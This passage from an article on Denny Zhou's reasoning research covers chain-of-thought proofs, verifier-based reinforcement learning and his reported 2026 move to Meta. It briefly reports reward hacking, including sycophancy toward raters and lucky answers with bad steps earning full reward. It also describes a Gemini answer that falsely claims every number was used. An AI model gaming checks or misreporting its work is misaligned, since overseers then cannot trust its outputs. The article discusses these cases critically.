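| Both: instruction, and answers weighted by Δ | 48.4 | 87.0 |

Neither model had been instruction-tuned. The method improves results substantially without any prompt, but on PaLM-2, simply telling the model to think step by step worked better and took about a tenth of the computation. The method is more useful as evidence of what a model can already do than for getting answers.

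The evidence holds for fairly simple problems, since Wang and Zhou found correct paths when a solution took one or two steps, but the models struggled with three or more. On the coin-flip task from the chain-of-thought paper, accuracy rose from 70 to 94 per cent with two rounds, but only from 48 to 55 per cent with four, because the model lost track of the coin's state. They concluded that worked examples teach the model a procedure for such artificial tasks, whereas for everyday maths they mostly bring out something it has already learned. The method also needs a short, identifiable answer, since Δ means little for an essay.

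### What intermediate steps add

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave a mathematical explanation of why writing out steps helps. Zhou wrote the paper with three researchers at Stanford.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, called its depth. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time, which is fast, but the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Some problems need a long sequence of operations, each using the result of the last. When the model writes a token, that token goes back in at the bottom layer, and the next calculation can start from there.

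Li and colleagues compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that if a transformer of fixed depth stores each number with a fixed number of bits and answers directly, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. This class does not include telling whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s.

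A very short chain doesn't help. If the input has length n and the model writes about log n binary tokens, there are only about n possible chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel. Longer chains do help:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with roughly T(n) gates can solve, where T(n) is any polynomial, such as n². The right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve by writing roughly T(n) intermediate tokens. The log n is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the 1 means that each number is stored in a fixed number of bits.

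The proof has the transformer write one token per gate. The information about each position in the text includes the type of the next gate and where its inputs are. The model looks up those inputs, computes the gate and writes the result. For example, in a circuit for "x₂ and not x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first token is NOT 0, which is 1. The second is 1 AND 1, which gives the answer, 1. Li and colleagues say a row of dots did not help in the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments because dots carry no results forward.

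They also trained small transformers on four tasks. In one, which required combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, the networks were right about 20 per cent of the time without a chain of thought, no better than guessing. With one, they learned the task well. To test whether the chain helped only by providing more information during training, Li and colleagues gave other networks the same intermediate results as training targets but did not let them write these down before answering. Those networks did much worse on the tasks that need a long sequence of operations.

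William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had reached related results a few months earlier. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they found that a chain whose length grows logarithmically with the input's adds little to what a transformer can compute, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more. The limits on direct answers may matter less in practice than in theory, because real inputs are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) calculates that, for a family of problems that includes the five-object task, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for inputs of up to about 440,000.

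Zhou described the theorem more boldly in public, as mathematical proof that transformers "can solve any problem" if they can generate as many reasoning tokens as they need. On the forum Hacker News, candiddevmike quoted the line and objected that the same is true of humans, given enough generations. Another commenter, wizzwizz4, made the more important point that being able to represent any algorithm does not help a model find the right one.

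In the proof, someone who already knows the circuit has to build it into the transformer, and the transformer can be different for every input length. In the experiments, too, Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand and trained the networks on them. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will produce it or how many examples that would take. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) examines how many examples training needs. "Any problem" is also too broad, because some problems need so many gates that no computer could ever write out the tokens.

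### From prompting to trained reasoning

Zhou set out his wider views mainly in talks. Between June 2022 and September 2023 he gave eleven talks titled "Teach Language Models to Reason", including keynotes at the Large Language Model Day of KDD, a data-mining conference, and at the opening of Yale's Institute for Foundations of Data Science. In 2024 he was general chair of the first Conference on Language Modeling. That September he gave the opening lecture of a Berkeley course on AI agents, according to the notes in *Lecture 01* (2024). His slides for a Stanford lecture on 29 April 2025 contain the fullest account of his views.

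Zhou defines reasoning as the intermediate tokens between a question and its answer. A model asked to join the last letters of "artificial intelligence" reasons in this sense if it picks out "l" and "e" before answering "le", but not if it writes "le" straight away. This definition avoids arguments about whether a model thinks like a person, and Zhou reminded his audience that models predict tokens and "are not humans". But it does not settle whether the answer depends on the steps, a question the 2022 paper had also left open. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) cites cases where a model made a mistake in its steps and silently corrected it in the answer.

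By 2025 Zhou had become less enthusiastic about prompting, the method his team was known for. He called it "weird", because nobody asking a person a question would first show them similar problems with solutions, or add "let's think step by step". Fine-tuning on solutions written by people removes the need for such prompts, but he said that models trained this way did not generalise well to new problems, and that scaling up did not help much.

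Zhou preferred reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions. The model writes solutions to a set of problems, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the cycle repeats. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model adds up the prime numbers to 19 and gives 77, and the program awards 1 point because the answer matches. Zhou argued that training should directly optimise the desired result, correct answers, rather than resemblance to human solutions. He considered a reliable checker more important than the choice of learning algorithm.

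This fits with the self-correction paper. Huang and colleagues had objected to using correct answers to guide a model at test time, because anyone who has the answer doesn't need the model. In training, the answers are known and the aim is to do better on other problems. But the checker usually tests only the result, so a lucky answer with bad steps earns the same reward as a sound one. Course slides from IRDTA, which runs training schools, list this as the main risk of the approach.

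One of Zhou's own slides shows why checking matters. To illustrate how reasoning can emerge without exhaustive search, he asked Gemini 2.0 to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. The model factored 2025 as 45 × 45 and answered (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1). The arithmetic is right, but the 6 is missing, even though the output included a statement that every number had been used. Changing the second bracket to 6 × 3 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1 solves the puzzle.

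Zhou still saw a use for self-consistency after this kind of training. Suppose a model gives one wrong solution a probability of 0.3 and three correct solutions 0.2 each. The most probable solution is wrong, but the correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, so sampling many solutions and voting on the answer will usually find it. For free-text answers, where votes are hard to count, his team had the model pick the response most consistent with the others.

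He acknowledged that reinforcement learning of this kind works only where a program can check the answer. He named tasks without a single verifiable answer, and real applications rather than benchmarks, as the areas for the next breakthroughs.

Zhou has said little in public about AI risk or governance, and his Stanford slides do not discuss either. He came closest in the introduction to the sycophancy paper, where he and his co-authors described sycophancy as a basic form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the preferences of the people who rate it. They wrote that preventing this is important because models may one day solve problems that humans cannot.

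## The move to Meta in 2026 and the later careers of his collaborators

Zhou moved from Google to Meta around February 2026, according to press reports that appear to be based on his LinkedIn page. On 26 June, QbitAI reported that the page listed him as a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Meta's AI division formed in 2025. He had been there for about four months, and neither he nor Meta had announced the move.

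Other accounts add little independent evidence. Two days later, a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, *Google DeepMind has lost six researchers to Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (Drecksler, 2026), described the move as visible only in Zhou's changed LinkedIn title. Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026), an automatically generated list of researchers' moves, marks Zhou's entry as based on a single public report. It bases the month of his move on a report that he had been at Meta for about four months by 18 June. That date is eight days before the QbitAI article, but both dates suggest that he started in the second half of February.

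Zhou's move to Meta is very likely real, because people write their own LinkedIn entries and his title had changed. The month is approximate. His title doesn't show whether he leads a team, as he did at Google, and what he works on at Meta is not public.

Some of the pages that place Zhou at Google are old, so they are not evidence against the move. In January 2026, about a month before the reported move, his homepage still listed him at Google DeepMind. Its footer says it was last updated on 29 March 2023, although the page lists a talk from that September. His Google Research profile is also out of date, since it still places his team in Google Brain.

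Meta's own publications don't establish whether Zhou works there. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the MSL team's paper on a small model for home computers, lists more than 300 contributors. Five have the surname Zhou, but none is Denny or Dengyong. His absence is weak evidence, because the list covers only one model and also omits Jason Wei, even though *Wired* had reported on his move to Meta in July 2025. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on a larger model, credits whole teams and names only one person, as a contact.

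### Reasoning work at Meta

MSL's models use methods close to those Zhou recommended in his 2025 Stanford lecture. To train Muse Glimmer, the team collected solutions generated by the larger Muse Spark and kept those that earned a high enough reward. Muse Glimmer then generated its own solutions, with feedback from Muse Spark on each token. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks and answers that passed automatic checks.

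A user can also choose how much the model reasons, with a one-line setting that has four levels. The team trained this by having the model attempt the same problem at several levels and penalising the length of its solutions according to the level. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge, the results were as follows:

| Reasoning level | Average tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
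| Low | 557 | 76.9 |
| Medium | 1,180 | 79.3 |
| High | 2,453 | 80.1 |
| Extra high | 3,397 | 80.0 |

Raising the reasoning level from low to high uses more than four times as many tokens and adds about three points. The highest level adds no more points. Longer reasoning can also lower scores. On a test of multi-step tasks in Hindi, the score fell from 59.7 per cent at medium to 53.6 per cent at high.

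Nothing public connects Zhou to this work, and Meta was building the Muse models before he is thought to have arrived. The Muse Glimmer team says that the model's initial training data ends on 4 January 2026, and that the team recorded predictions from Muse Spark, the larger model, while Muse Spark was still in training.

### Departures from Google DeepMind

Zhou's move came early in a year of prominent departures from Google. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) published figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In spring 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12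 of them for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two, so it was still growing, but much more slowly. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of hires. Zeki relied on public information and excluded managers and executives, so its figures may not include Zhou, who was a research director.

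Zhou's reasons for leaving are unknown. Current and former staff told Nolan that people had recently left for several reasons, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Drecksler mentioned reports that Google was concentrating its computing power on coding. These explanations concern the departures as a group, and Zhou was not among the 13 departing staff Nolan named.

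It is also unclear who took over his team, or whether it still exists as a separate group. Thang Luong's Superhuman Reasoning team is a different team. Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations.

### Former collaborators

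Five people wrote all three of the 2022 prompting papers with Zhou: Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang, Quoc Le, Dale Schuurmans and Ed Chi. The table also includes Xinyun Chen and Jerry Wei, who worked with Zhou on self-correction and sycophancy. For everyone except Jason Wei and Le, the affiliation in the last column comes from a paper written with Zhou and may be out of date.

| Collaborator | Main work with Zhou | Latest known post |
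|---|---|---|
| Jason Wei | The three prompting papers; first author on chain of thought | Meta, reported July 2025; possible later move |
| Xuezhi Wang | The three prompting papers; first author on self-consistency; reasoning without a prompt | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
| Quoc Le | The three prompting papers | Discovery Loop, August 2026 |
| Dale Schuurmans | Graph methods in 2006; the three prompting papers | Google Brain, 2022 |
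| Ed Chi | The three prompting papers | Google Brain, 2022 |
| Xinyun Chen | SpreadsheetCoder; models that debug their own programs; self-correction | Google DeepMind, 2023 |
| Jerry Wei | Sycophancy | Google DeepMind, 2023 |

Of these seven, only Jason Wei is known to have gone to Meta before Zhou. Wired reported that he was leaving OpenAI with Hyung Won Chung, the first author of a 2022 paper on instruction tuning that Zhou co-wrote. But Keenable lists Wei among the people who changed laboratories in 2026, again based on a single report. That could be his 2025 move with the wrong date, or a later move away from Meta. He was probably at Meta when Zhou arrived, but may have left since.

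Other past co-authors seem to have ended up at Meta too. The list of contributors to Muse Glimmer includes the names of a co-author of the chain-of-thought paper (Fei Xia), MobileBERT's first author (Zhiqing Sun), one of the Stanford researchers behind the 2024 proof about intermediate steps (Tengyu Ma), and the scratchpad paper's first author (Maxwell Nye). The list gives no biographies, so any one of these could be a different person with the same name, though it is unlikely that all of them are. It dates from October 2026 and doesn't show who was at Meta in February. Drecksler also reported that Dawn Song, who worked with Zhou and Chen on the 2020 system for SCAN, had gone to Meta.

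Le stayed at Google until August 2026, when he left to launch a startup, Discovery Loop, with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had also co-written a 2022 paper with Zhou about abilities that appear in large language models but not in smaller ones.

Barret Zoph, another co-author of that paper, returned to Google in August 2026, according to Keenable. He had earlier spent six years at Google Brain before joining OpenAI, where he became a vice president of research, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and briefly went back to OpenAI before his return to Google.

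Zhou has so many co-authors that his citation total is a poor guide to what he personally contributed. Services such as Google Scholar credit each author with every citation, whatever their share of the work. The instruction-tuning paper has 31 names on Zhou's homepage, and the author list for PaLM is so long that he shortened it and left out his own name. Yet he gets the same credit for a citation of PaLM as for one of the least-to-most paper, where he was the first author. A high total does show that other researchers have found the papers useful or worth discussing, even if some cite them to disagree.
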